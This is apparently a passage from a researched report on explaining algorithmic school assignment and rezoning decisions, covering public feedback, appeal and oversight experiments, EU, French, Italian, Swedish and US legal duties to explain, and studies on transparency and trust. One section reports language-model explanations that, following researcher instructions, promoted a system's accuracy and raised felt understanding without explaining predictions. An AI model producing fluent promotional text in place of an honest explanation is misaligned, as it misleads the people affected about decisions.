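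Wake County Public School System staff answered the question "My school is affected by this proposal. Is this a final decision?" by explaining that the 2026–27 plan was an initial draft. They invited comments through an online forum and gave the date when the board would review them. The school system's *Assignment Planning Process* had a "What's next?" section that listed meeting dates, marked the June focus groups as completed and linked to a summary of them.

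Fort Bend ISD's *Long-Range Boundary Planning* (2026) lists the remaining steps by month: public review in January, a board workshop on the feedback in February and a vote in March. The survey closed on January 25, and the district had published the results by February 10. Residents could see what others had said before the planned vote, while the feedback might still affect the decision.

A timetable is also a promise that a district can break. San Francisco's board voted in 2018 to replace its assignment system, so families there have some reason to be cautious about a 2027 date. A district that misses a date should probably announce the delay and the new date on the page where it posted the original, since parents who find an old date there will assume that nobody is maintaining the page.

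### Telling people what their comments changed

Closing the feedback loop means telling people what they said, what the district did about it and why. Overney and colleagues cite this as a design principle for policymaking with large numbers of people, to be followed at every stage, not just at the end. They did not test it, and they list the lack of such loops in BoundarEase as a limitation.

Publishing a summary of public comments is easier than showing what they changed. Wake County Public School System has listed requests from its public sessions, including one to "clarify and share stability rules as early as possible". People who attended can check that someone wrote their point down, but not whether it had any effect. The October 2026 board meeting was meant to go further, with staff responses and recommended adjustments based on the feedback also on the agenda.

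Answering everyone separately would be a lot of work. At five minutes each, replies to the BoundarEase district's 10,000 or so pieces of feedback would take about 830 hours, or almost 21 weeks of one person's full-time work. Sorting comments by goal and by school would make the job manageable, and a district could then publish entries like these invented ones:

> **Feeder patterns, Oak Hill.** 412 people asked us to send all Oak Hill students to the same middle school. We have done this in Draft 2. The change adds about four minutes to the drive for 60 of the students.
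>
> **Utilisation, West High.** 230 people asked us to lower the limit from 120% of capacity to 110%. We have not done this. The school has 1,500 places, so we would have to move another 150 students, and the nearest school with room is 25 minutes away.

The West High entry may do more for the district's credibility than the Oak Hill one, because any district can find a popular request that it was happy to grant. The West High entry gives the reason for a refusal, which shows that someone considered the request. It also gives opponents a figure to dispute, for example if they know of a nearer school with room.

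BoundarEase let parents click on a statistic, such as the change in travel time, and add it to their comments, which made the comments easier to sort. One parent had read 2,200 pages of comments from the real rezoning and found "an awful lot of emotion" but little data. Three parents wanted more structure, such as a separate box for each goal. A district should also keep a free-text box, because others complained that their district's surveys had left no room for nuance or for explaining an answer.

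The Swedish research on politicians who listened and explained gives some reason to expect that reporting back would help, as long as people believe someone listened. A specific account of what changed is harder to dismiss than a general "we heard you". But an honest account also shows when little changed, so a district whose survey hardly affected its map, as in Winston-Salem, might lose support by giving one.

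### Does a right to appeal make a decision seem fairer?

People often want an explanation, human involvement and a chance to appeal together, so it is hard to tell which matters. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) separated their effects in an online experiment with 267 people. Everyone read about Kim, a fictional bank customer whose loan application had been refused with the help of an algorithm.

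The researchers randomly varied four things:

- **Explanation.** Some participants saw only which facts the bank had asked for. Others also saw how much each fact had counted and what would have had to be different for Kim to get the loan.
- **Human oversight.** Either the system worked alone, or a bank employee checked the cases in which it had low confidence.
- **Appeal.** Kim could not appeal, could object and add information for the same system to reconsider, or could ask a new person to decide again from the same information.
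- **Stakes.** The loan was for a house or a holiday.

Participants then rated the fairness of the information Kim had received, the procedure and the overall decision process on scales from −3 to 3.

Explanations improved ratings of the information, and appeals improved ratings of the procedure. Both effects were fairly large. Leaving aside variation due to the other factors, explanations accounted for 22% of the variation in information ratings, and appeals for 14% of the variation in procedure ratings. The two kinds of appeal did about equally well. Procedure ratings were also more closely linked to overall fairness. A one-point difference in procedure ratings went with a 0.87-point difference in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 points for information ratings.

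Some of the effect of appeals is nearly true by definition, because one of the seven questions averaged into the procedure rating was about whether the decision could be corrected. Appeals accounted for 46% of the variation in answers to that question, which mostly shows that participants had noticed them. The questions about voice and influence are more informative.

| What Kim could do after the refusal | Kim had a voice | Kim had influence over the result |
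|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a new person to decide | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Participants thought the procedure was better with an appeal, which raised the rating for voice by more than a point. But all the averages stayed below zero, so participants still didn't think Kim had much of a say. Many wanted Kim to be able to discuss the decision with someone or negotiate, but the appeals allowed neither.

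An explanation didn't make the right to appeal more valuable, but participants only read about the appeal. Someone who had to write one might find the explanation much more useful, since it is hard to argue with a decision without knowing the reasons for it. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how people feel after an appeal, especially an unsuccessful one. Participants were also judging a stranger's refusal, and a family that has just lost its school may be harder to please. Yurrita and colleagues note that in one of the few earlier experiments, by Vaccaro and colleagues, none of the appeal designs made a decision seem fairer.

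### Does it help if a human decides?

Human oversight made no detectable difference to how fair participants thought Kim's procedure was. The data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. Yet in their written answers, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, including some who had read that an employee checked uncertain cases.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave the human a bigger role and got a different result. They asked 223 people about a city that used an algorithm to look for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the system's output led directly to a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant evaluated each output and decided whether to send the letter. On the same scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the process about 1.25 points fairer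 when the civil servant decided. They also thought the decision maker was more competent and had more integrity, and these two judgements seemed to account for the difference in fairness ratings.

The most likely reason for the conflicting results is that a person who makes every decision is more reassuring than one who checks a few. Yurrita and colleagues suggest this explanation, but because they also changed the setting and the questions, it remains plausible rather than established. Even with the civil servant, ratings of how much the decision maker cared about the people affected were still negative, though they rose from −1.68 to −0.49.

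A school board that votes on a map formally has the bigger role, but its role in practice depends on what the members can do. If they see a single finished map an hour before the vote, their role is closer to the bank employee's than to the civil servant's. A district that says "the board decided" to reassure families should be able to point to alternatives the board considered or changes it made.

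In the rental study, participants who agreed more with the city's rental policy rated the decision maker's integrity slightly higher, by about a quarter of a point for each point of agreement. Similarly, parents who reject a district's goals may think less of the people applying them, even if staff explain the map clearly.

### Knowing the next step and being able to change the result

A family can see from a page of dates when things will happen, but this gives them no power over what happens. A board can publish an excellent timetable after it has already made up its mind, or forget to announce its meetings while it is still open to persuasion.

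The experiment about Kim doesn't show whether information helps without power over the decision, because it combined the two. Participants who read about an appeal had no reason to doubt that it was genuine. The Swedish experiment on school money comes closer to testing information alone. Letting students discuss a decision that experts would make had almost no effect on acceptance. A timetable alone offers even less than a discussion, so it seems unlikely to increase acceptance much.

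Publishing dates can be worthwhile even if it doesn't increase trust in the district. A family that knows the date of the final vote can decide when to apply for another school or change its childcare. In the loan experiment, 47 participants mentioned the speed of an automated process, which would let Kim look for money elsewhere.

A district could test this fairly cheaply by randomly showing survey respondents one of three closing pages: a plain thank-you, a timetable, or a timetable with a commitment to publish what changed and why. It could then ask everyone how legitimate the process seemed, both immediately and after the vote. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a small difference of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 400 people per page, or 1,200 in all. The test could only measure the effect of information, because a district can't randomly give some families more power over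 a map they all share. To study the effect of power, researchers would need to compare rezonings in which boards were more and less willing to change the draft.

The holiday-rental interviews by Yurrita and colleagues suggest what people would want from a process with real power. Interviewees saw a mock warning letter, which gave them six weeks to object by phone, and a list of the facts that had raised their risk score, such as the street and the floor area. The list didn't satisfy them, and one said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

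Many interviewees wanted a human reviewer who would actively help resolve the problem, and they doubted that an automated reviewer could change the result. Some thought it unfair to have to correct the system's mistakes at all, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One proposed that an official contact the flagged person before sending any warning, to explain the reasons and discuss them. If the system was wrong, the official would stop it from flagging that person again.

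Interviewees preferred to handle their own cases individually, but thought that challenging the system itself would be more feasible as a group. Families facing a rezoning need both options, because they might want to change either a particular child's assignment or the boundary itself. Wake's stability rule lets a reassigned student stay for eighth grade, which doesn't require moving the boundary. A district can grant that kind of request at any time, even after the vote, as long as the school has room.

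The other is the boundary itself. If one street appeals successfully, another street that knew nothing about the appeal may lose its school, as with blocks A and B, which competed for the last space at South. Objections to the boundary should therefore be raised before the vote, when everyone can respond. A page of next steps should state the last date on which comments can change the map and what a family can still ask for afterwards.

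Some of this work could start before anyone objects. *Contestability on the Margins* suggests that a system should ask applicants for more information when their case is very close to the dividing line, which might avoid a wrong refusal and an appeal. Before publishing a draft, school planners could similarly identify the blocks that change schools in only some of the program's runs and ask the residents what the data have missed.

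## What explanation does the law require?

School districts usually choose whether to publish a timetable or answer comments, but the law sometimes requires a public body to explain a decision. The duty to explain is strongest when the decision is about a particular person. A child placed by a matching program can therefore often demand more explanation than a family whose street changes schools because a board voted for a new map.

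### Meaningful information under EU data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies and public bodies in the European Union handle personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions made entirely by computer that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 15 lets a person subject to such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

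The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The company told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court handling the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

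An expert appointed by that court thought she needed the mathematical formula, the data about her, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to let her check the answer by listing other scores it had calculated in the same way over about a year.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the woman can understand which of her data it used. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from this duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

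The company also can't refuse to explain just by citing secrecy. If it believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that national law can't impose a general rule against access to trade secrets.

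Jon's letter in the earlier school-match example would probably meet this standard, because it names the facts about him that affected the result and shows what would have changed it. A full technical specification of deferred acceptance probably would not meet the standard.

A school match looks like an automated decision under the GDPR, since no official decides individual placements. It might still count as one even if an official signed it. In *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the law firm Arthur Cox describes an earlier ruling in which the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision because another company "draws strongly" on it.

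A rezoning fits the GDPR much less well. A board that debates a map and votes on it has not left the decision to a computer, and an optimiser that works with student numbers for each planning unit doesn't assess individual students. A parent can still ask to see the data the authority holds about their child and have mistakes corrected.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover school assignment?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a human makes the final decision. It applies when a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, by Agent Liability EU, notes that the organisation using the system must provide the explanation,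 so a parent would ask the school authority, not the software company.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to "assign natural persons" to educational institutions at any level. The European Commission's draft examples include a municipal system that assigns pupils to public schools using their address, catchment areas, school capacity and siblings.

In that example, the catchment boundaries are an input. The examples do not include a program that draws the boundaries, but the list is not exhaustive. A parent could argue that moving a boundary assigns every child inside it to a school. The authority could reply that the program assigns areas, not people, and the Act's wording seems to support that reply. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so the board's vote would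 not settle the matter.

The software must also count as AI. The Act's definition requires a system to infer from its input how to generate its output. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are unclear about optimisers. They list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but exclude some systems that improve established optimisation methods. They also exclude classical heuristics and programs that only carry out fixed human rules. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties similarly notes that the guidelines exclude certain optimisation systems but give optimising a cost function as an example of an AI system's objective.

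Deferred acceptance probably falls outside the definition, because people wrote all its rules and the computer only applies them. A boundary optimiser is more likely to count as AI, since it searches through maps that nobody specified in advance. But such optimisation software has been in use for decades, and under the guidelines, long-established use is a sign that a system does only basic data processing.

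The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added a category for "AI systems based on search and optimisation" to a list used in certifying AI systems. The new category confirms that some optimisers can be AI systems but does not specify which ones.

The same regulation postponed the main high-risk rules for uses such as school assignment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not change Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the postponed rules include the one that classifies systems as high-risk, so an authority could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027.

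Some families may have to wait even longer. If a public authority starts using a system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply. For now, a parent in the EU would do better to rely on the GDPR or national law.

### France: a duty to explain individual decisions

French law avoids the question of what counts as AI. Under the code governing relations between the public and the administration, a public body must tell people when it has based an individual decision on an algorithm, even if an official was involved. Anyone who receives such a decision can then ask for four things in intelligible form:

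- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed and where they came from
- the parameters, and any weights, applied to the person's own case
- the operations the algorithm carried out

These rules should apply to Affelnet, the system that assigns pupils to public upper secondary schools using points for things such as grades and home address. A family that received all four items could recalculate its child's points and spot a wrong address or grade. But the list doesn't expressly include the cut-off score. Without it, the family would know the child's score but not how close the child came to getting a place.

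The law requires less explanation for university admission. People apply through a national platform, Parcoursup, and a committee for each course decides how to rank them, sometimes using its own formulas. The government published the code of the central procedure in 2018, but Parliament kept the committees' deliberations confidential. Rejected applicants can therefore ask for the criteria and the academic reasons for the decision, but not for everything on the general list.

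In 2020, France's Constitutional Council upheld this exception on the condition that every institution publish a report after admissions end. The report must state the criteria and how far the institution used algorithms. It helps next year's applicants choose courses and lets outsiders examine the process, but it can't show rejected applicants how their own files were ranked.

### Italy: an algorithm must be knowable

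Italy's highest administrative court developed a broader duty in two cases brought by teachers. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used software to post newly hired teachers around the country and later to handle transfers. Teachers complained that the software had ignored their preferences and sent some of them far from home for no reason they could discover.

In April 2019, the Consiglio di Stato (2019) accepted that public bodies may use algorithms, but held that an algorithm must be "knowable". This requirement covers who made it, how they developed it, how it reaches decisions, what priorities it follows and which data it treats as relevant. The authority must translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, in terms people can read and understand. Judges must also be able to review the rule, including the data fed into it. The court found the procedure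 itself defective because nobody could understand how the software had assigned posts.

A second ruling by the Consiglio di Stato in December (2019) concerned teachers who said an unknown and malfunctioning algorithm had decided their transfers. The court added that an algorithm should not be the only basis for a decision and must not discriminate. It also held that software companies can't rely on commercial confidentiality, because they accept the need for transparency when they supply tools for exercising public power.

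The Italian duty is broader than the GDPR's because it also covers how the algorithm was developed and what its priorities are. In Winston-Salem, for example, it would cover both the final definition of low socioeconomic status and the team's reasons for changing it. But Italy's general law on administrative procedure doesn't require reasons for measures that apply to everyone, and the teachers' cases concerned individual postings. It is therefore unclear how much the rulings would help parents challenge a boundary.

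### Gothenburg: who has to prove the mistake?

In 2020, the Swedish city of Gothenburg used an algorithm to make about 12,000 school placements. It measured distance to school in a straight line, although a river runs through the city. Suppose a child lives 800 metres from a school on the opposite bank and 1,500 metres from one on the same side. If the nearest bridge is two kilometres along the river, the child would have to walk more than four kilometres to the school that the algorithm counts as closer.

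*AI and Algorithms in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), a Stockholm School of Economics account of a seminar by its researcher Charlotta Kronblad, reports that the system sent over 1,000 children to schools they would not have attended if it had followed school law. Other accounts put the number at about 700. Vinge and Fjaestad's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025) includes a chapter by Kronblad on the case, and its table of contents describes the algorithm as "miscoded".

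When the placements were challenged in court, the challenger had the burden of proof, which was hard for a parent to meet. A family can show that its own child has a long walk, but it needs access to the program or to many other families' results to show that the program used the wrong rule for thousands of children.

The Italian court took the opposite approach to a similar lack of information. It treated the ministry's failure to make the algorithm understandable as a reason to rule against it, so the teachers didn't have to work out what had gone wrong in the software. A right to an explanation is much weaker if an authority can win without providing one.

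Gothenburg's error was also easy to explain. Any parent living near the river would have understood what was wrong from one sentence, "We measured the distance to each school in a straight line."

### What can American parents demand?

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. Constitutional due process can require a hearing, but courts distinguish decisions about individuals from rules that apply to many people.

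The Supreme Court drew this line in two cases from Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), it held that property owners were entitled to a hearing on what each had to pay for paving a street. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it refused a hearing to an owner who objected to a 40% increase in the valuation of all taxable property in the city. The Court reasoned that when a rule affects many people, they can't all have an individual say, and their protection lies in their power over those who make the rule.

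A school board's vote on boundaries usually falls under *Bi-Metallic*, and courts have generally found no constitutional right to attend a particular public school. Under *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), a student facing even a short suspension is entitled to hear the accusation and, if they deny it, an explanation of the evidence. By contrast, a student who must attend a different school for six years because of a new boundary usually has no such right.

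Due process can apply to algorithms that assess individuals. In 2017, a federal judge let Houston teachers pursue a claim that their school district rated them with secret software and gave them no meaningful way to check their scores. Their jobs were at stake, and the law protects a job more strongly than a place at a preferred school. The district settled, so there was no final ruling on what it had to disclose.

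For a rezoning, state laws on meetings and records are more useful. North Carolina, home to both Winston-Salem and Wake County, requires school boards to deliberate and vote in public, with limited exceptions, and generally to hold a public comment period each month. Parents can therefore watch the board decide and speak beforehand, but the public-comment rule doesn't require the board to answer them.

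Parents can also request public records, such as the program's weights, draft maps and staff emails. But North Carolina agencies don't have to create new records. If nobody wrote down why a street was reassigned, the district doesn't have to work it out. A counterfactual explanation for one block would normally count as a new record, so the district wouldn't have to write one. Exemptions for trade secrets and student privacy may prevent the release of other material.

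New York's law shows that this limit can be unclear. Agencies there don't have to create new records either, but the law doesn't count programming needed to retrieve stored data as creating one. The city's education department refused to compile school cut-offs because it would have to write new code. That reason may not have been sufficient, because finding a cut-off could count as retrieving data rather than as a new analysis.

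Two further rights concern the individual child. The federal Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents inspect their child's education records and ask for inaccurate ones to be corrected. This could help when a mistake in a grade or priority affects a school match. North Carolina also lets parents unhappy with an assignment apply for a different school, and ask the board for a hearing if it refuses. This might get their child moved, but it would not change the boundary.

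### How do these rights compare with what people ask for?

| What a family wants | After a school match | In a rezoning |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for its own result | A right in the EU if the decision is automated, and in France on request | Rarely a right; the published plan may help |
| The goals, priorities or weights | Those applied to the child in France; Italy's rulings go further | In the US, a records request if someone wrote them down |
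| Correct data | Access and correction in the EU and US | The same for the child's own records, but not for a bad enrolment forecast |
| The effect on other people | Little, because of privacy | Whatever figures the authority has published or must release |
| Its chances beforehand | Usually nothing, because these rights begin with a decision | Draft plans and meetings may give some warning |
| A way to change the result | Depends on national or local appeal rules | Public comment before the vote, and in some places a request for another school |

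The law comes closest to what people ask for on the form an explanation should take. The European and Italian courts both held that handing over a formula is not enough, and the parents who struggled with layered maps would probably agree. But to use most of these rights, a family must know they exist and make a request. None of them provides the kind of trusted adviser that many of the Oakland parents relied on.

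The explanation also comes too late for families choosing schools, who want to know their chances before they apply. Public meetings are better timed, but open-meeting and records laws give people access to information without requiring anyone to make it understandable. Many of the BoundarEase parents had lacked information they could understand.

After a rezoning, a right to an individual explanation can also be of little use to parents. Once the new boundary is in force, the authority assigns each child by looking up their address. If a parent asks for the reason, "your home is in South's zone" fully and accurately explains that assignment. But the parent wanted to know why the boundary moved, which the authority had decided earlier, for everyone.

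## Does more transparency produce more trust?

A public body that is thinking of disclosing more than the law requires will want to know how people are likely to react. Kizilcec (2016) took up this question in *How Much Information?* after hearing about a dispute over homework. Students in a large university class had noticed that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, and the students calmed down. When the instructor then announced both the original and the corrected grades, the students were upset again.

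### An experiment on peer grades

Kizilcec tested whether the same thing would happen in an online course, where learners graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted each essay's grade to allow for harsh or unreliable graders. The analysis covers 103 learners, who had also graded their own essays and so had an expected grade to compare with the one they received.

Each learner saw one of three randomly assigned versions of the page announcing their grade. The first gave only the grade. The second also explained that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for the graders' bias and accuracy. The third added each peer's grade and showed how the algorithm had adjusted it.

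Learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four answers into a trust score from 0 to 6, and counted learners as disappointed if the grade they had given themselves was more than 2 points above the one they received.

| What the page showed | Trust among disappointed learners | Trust among the others |
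|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system much less than the others did when the page showed only the grade. The gap disappeared when the page also explained the procedure, and returned when it added the raw grades. The amount of information had no detectable effect on trust averaged over all learners (p = 0.42), but its effect depended on whether the learner was disappointed (p = 0.035).

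Kizilcec concluded that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general rule. Judging from its test statistics, only about 20 disappointed learners saw the first version and about 15 saw the third. If half of those who saw the second version were disappointed too, the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 has a margin of error of roughly 0.8, so it could be chance. The fall from 3.72 to 2.77 is only slightly larger than its margin of error. The other learners also accounted for about two-fifths of the closing of the gap, because their trust was lower when they read about the procedure.

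The three versions differed in the kind of information they gave as well as the amount. The second told learners that the algorithm corrected for harsh graders, which is reassuring even to someone who doesn't understand the accompanying phrase "an expectation maximization algorithm". The third gave them new facts about their own result, such as how much their graders had disagreed. The drop in trust may therefore have come from those particular facts rather than the amount of information. Kizilcec mentions both possibilities and asks for replications in other settings.

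A school district would probably learn more about the effect of an explanation by surveying the families who didn't get the school they wanted. A survey of all families could show no effect, even if the explanation mattered a good deal to this group.

### Understanding more without trusting more

One of the four questions behind Kizilcec's trust score was about understanding, so the score could rise just because people felt better informed. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured understanding and trust separately in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They told 199 American online workers about an algorithm that decided who got into a master's programme. A control group saw only a list of the facts the algorithm considered, such as test scores and grades. Each of the other participants explored one of four displays.

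Two of the displays showed how each fact added to an applicant's score, and two showed only the facts and the decision. In each pair, one display let people change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while the other offered fixed examples.

Everyone then answered 12 quiz questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. The control group got 4.6 right on average. People who could see the calculation and change the details got 2.9 more right than the control group, and those who could only change the details got 2.3 more. People who saw fixed examples with the calculation got 1.3 more right. Those who saw fixed examples without it got about half a question more, which could be chance. The displays that let people change the details took five to seven minutes longer than the control group's list.

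The largest difference in trust from the control group was 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But with about 40 people in each group, the margin of error was around half a point, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It does show that a large gain in understanding does not necessarily bring a large gain in trust.

The participants' comments help explain why. One was uneasy about a machine making the final decision, and another thought an algorithm would miss exceptional cases. A third wanted to "sell my case to the admissions officer directly". Understanding the calculation better doesn't resolve any of these objections and might even confirm them.

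People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Showing participants the calculation raised their quiz scores but did not make them more confident that they understood the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made people aware of complexity they would otherwise have missed. A district that only asks parents whether an explanation was clear could therefore discard the explanation that taught them the most.

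### Explanations written by language models

Explanations that read smoothly can lead to the opposite error, where people feel informed but aren't. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people technical charts about seven systems that predict outcomes such as credit risk and heart attacks. Participants rated every chart both on its own and with an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

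The explanations raised people's rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose in all seven cases, and people with the least experience of such charts gained the most. This is encouraging because lay readers often struggle with charts, as the BoundarEase parents did.

But Truss and colleagues did not test what people actually understood. In their analysis, the gain in felt understanding accounts for nearly all of the gain in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points). Each person gave both ratings at the same time, so the analysis can't establish that one caused the other, and a pleasant, fluent text might have raised both.

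A further complication is that the researchers instructed the model to end its explanations by describing how the chart helps users, including any available improvements in accuracy. For a factory inspection system, the model therefore wrote that charts like this one had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain the prediction. If a district gave a language model similar instructions for a rezoning letter, the result might be a fluent letter that promotes the plan rather than explaining it.

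### Reasons for the decision or access to the system?

A public body can publish an algorithm's code and data or give reasons for each decision. Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) compared the two approaches in experiments about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Giving reasons increased trust more than publishing code and data did. It also raised trust in the human decision-maker to some extent, but the effects were not consistent across the two cases.

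Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the study in China. They confirmed that reasons increase trust but found that access also mattered. FORRT therefore lists the outcome as "mixed" in its online atlas of replications, under the entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. The finding about reasons now looks fairly secure, but the claim that access does little may hold only in some countries.

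Experiments of this kind probably understate the value of access to code and data. A participant who is told that the code is public has no time to benefit from it. In a real city, few parents would read a matching program's code, but one with the right skills can check it on behalf of thousands. New York parents compared data and found that lottery numbers had been reused, which a letter giving each family the reasons for its result would not have revealed.

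In a related debate, De Fine Licht has favoured publishing the reasons for a decision over opening up the process that led to it. The title of an article cited in *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's visa system, calls explanations "key when trying to produce perceived legitimacy". Reasons are easier to absorb than months of meetings and drafts, but officials write them afterwards and can leave out the awkward parts. A parent who wants to know whether the board seriously considered another map needs some view of the process.

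Another Dutch team found that the type of explanation mattered less than expected. For *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations. In a representative sample of 717 people, explaining the procedure, the reasons or both raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested giving participants specific instructions for getting the result they wanted. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to the visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

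### What a rejected family responds to

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested the effect of giving reasons for a decision much closer to school assignment. They showed letters from public authorities to 4,250 people in Germany, chosen to match the adult population under 70 in age, gender and education. In one letter, the authority refused a mother a place for her daughter at the bilingual daycare centres she had chosen, all within walking distance of home. The other letters concerned a refugee's request to move and an application to a master's programme.

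Each participant read a letter with one style of explanation. The letter either was signed by an official or stated that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated, each from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table gives the results for daycare.

| What the letter added to the refusal | Gain in fairness | Lead of human over automated decision |
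|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.63 |
| A statement that the authority follows the applicable regulations | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| The general rule, including that places depend on the centres' capacity | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| The rule, and that the mother could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | 1.06 | 0.36 |
| The rule, and that her chosen centres had no free places | 1.46 | 0.26 |

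Giving an individual reason helped about twice as much as giving the general rule. More information consistently helped in these letters, which seems to conflict with Kizilcec's result. But even the fullest letter added only a couple of sentences, which may be well short of too much information.

The two individual reasons, the plain cause and the counterfactual, did about equally well across all three cases combined. For daycare, though, the plain cause did clearly better, possibly because the mother wanted a centre she could walk to, so telling her to look further away sounded like blaming her for the refusal. People could easily read a rezoning letter as blaming them in the same way.

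A statement that the authority follows the regulations raised the fairness rating by a third of a point (second row of the table). This is uncomfortable because every authority is supposed to follow the regulations, so the statement contains no information. In the university case, when an official had signed the letter, the statement did about as well as an individual reason.

All these people were judging somebody else's refusal. People can also rate a decision as fair without being willing to deal with the authority again. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys and experiments, describes a study in which more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again.

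### Telling people that a computer took part

A district that explains its decision honestly has to mention the software, and that alone can change people's reactions. In the German experiment, the computer's decisions seemed less fair under every style of explanation, although giving individual reasons cut the gap by more than half. The same review describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich, in which people saw fully automated public decisions as illegitimate but were more accepting when the software only supported a human.

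In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) varied the computer's role in more detail. They asked 1,598 Americans about three uses of prediction, including one in which a school admissions board considered how likely each applicant was to graduate. Participants rated the procedure without learning any results.

| Who decides | Fairness, school admissions (1–7) | Fairness, all three uses | Perceived accuracy, all three uses |
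|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 5.15 | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| People, who always do their own analysis as well as using the computer's | 5.29 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| People, who usually rely on the computer's analysis alone | 4.86 | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The computer alone | 4.70 | 4.64 | 4.83 |

For school admissions, telling people about the computer did not lower the rating as long as the board did its own analysis every time. The rating fell by about 0.3 points when the board usually relied on the computer, and by 0.45 when the computer decided alone. These drops are modest, and every average stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

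Context also mattered. When the police used predictions to decide where to search people for weapons, the officer and the computer scored almost the same (4.51 and 4.50). How people react to software seems to depend partly on what they think of the officials it would replace.

Perceived accuracy explains part of participants' preference for combining people and computers. It doesn't explain why they disliked leaving everything to the computer, since they thought it was about as accurate as people alone. Publishing evidence that the computer forecasts well would therefore probably not remove that dislike.

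Families may object less to deferred acceptance or a boundary optimiser than to a program that predicts whether a child will graduate, because neither involves a judgement about the child. The results still suggest that a district benefits from describing thorough human review, provided the review takes place.

Mentioning a computer may also make people want more explanation. *The Human Black-Box* reports three experiments, each with about 200 people, in which participants demanded more transparency when an algorithm made the decision than when a human did. In one version, the decision was about a defendant's risk of reoffending. The differences ranged from about 0.3 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. People may be asking too little of humans, since it can be just as hard to find out why a planner decided to move a street as why a program did.

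### How large is the effect overall?

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 in a meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* The average correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it was about 0.19, which means that explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust (0.19 squared).

The studies' results varied much more than chance would produce. The reported spread implies that the true correlation ranges from roughly zero in some settings to nearly 0.4 in others, which helps explain why individual experiments disagree.

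The average is also weak evidence of what a district would gain from a better letter. Atf and Lewis searched the computing literature, which covers many systems that people choose to use. A correlation may also arise partly because people who already trust a system rate its explanations generously.

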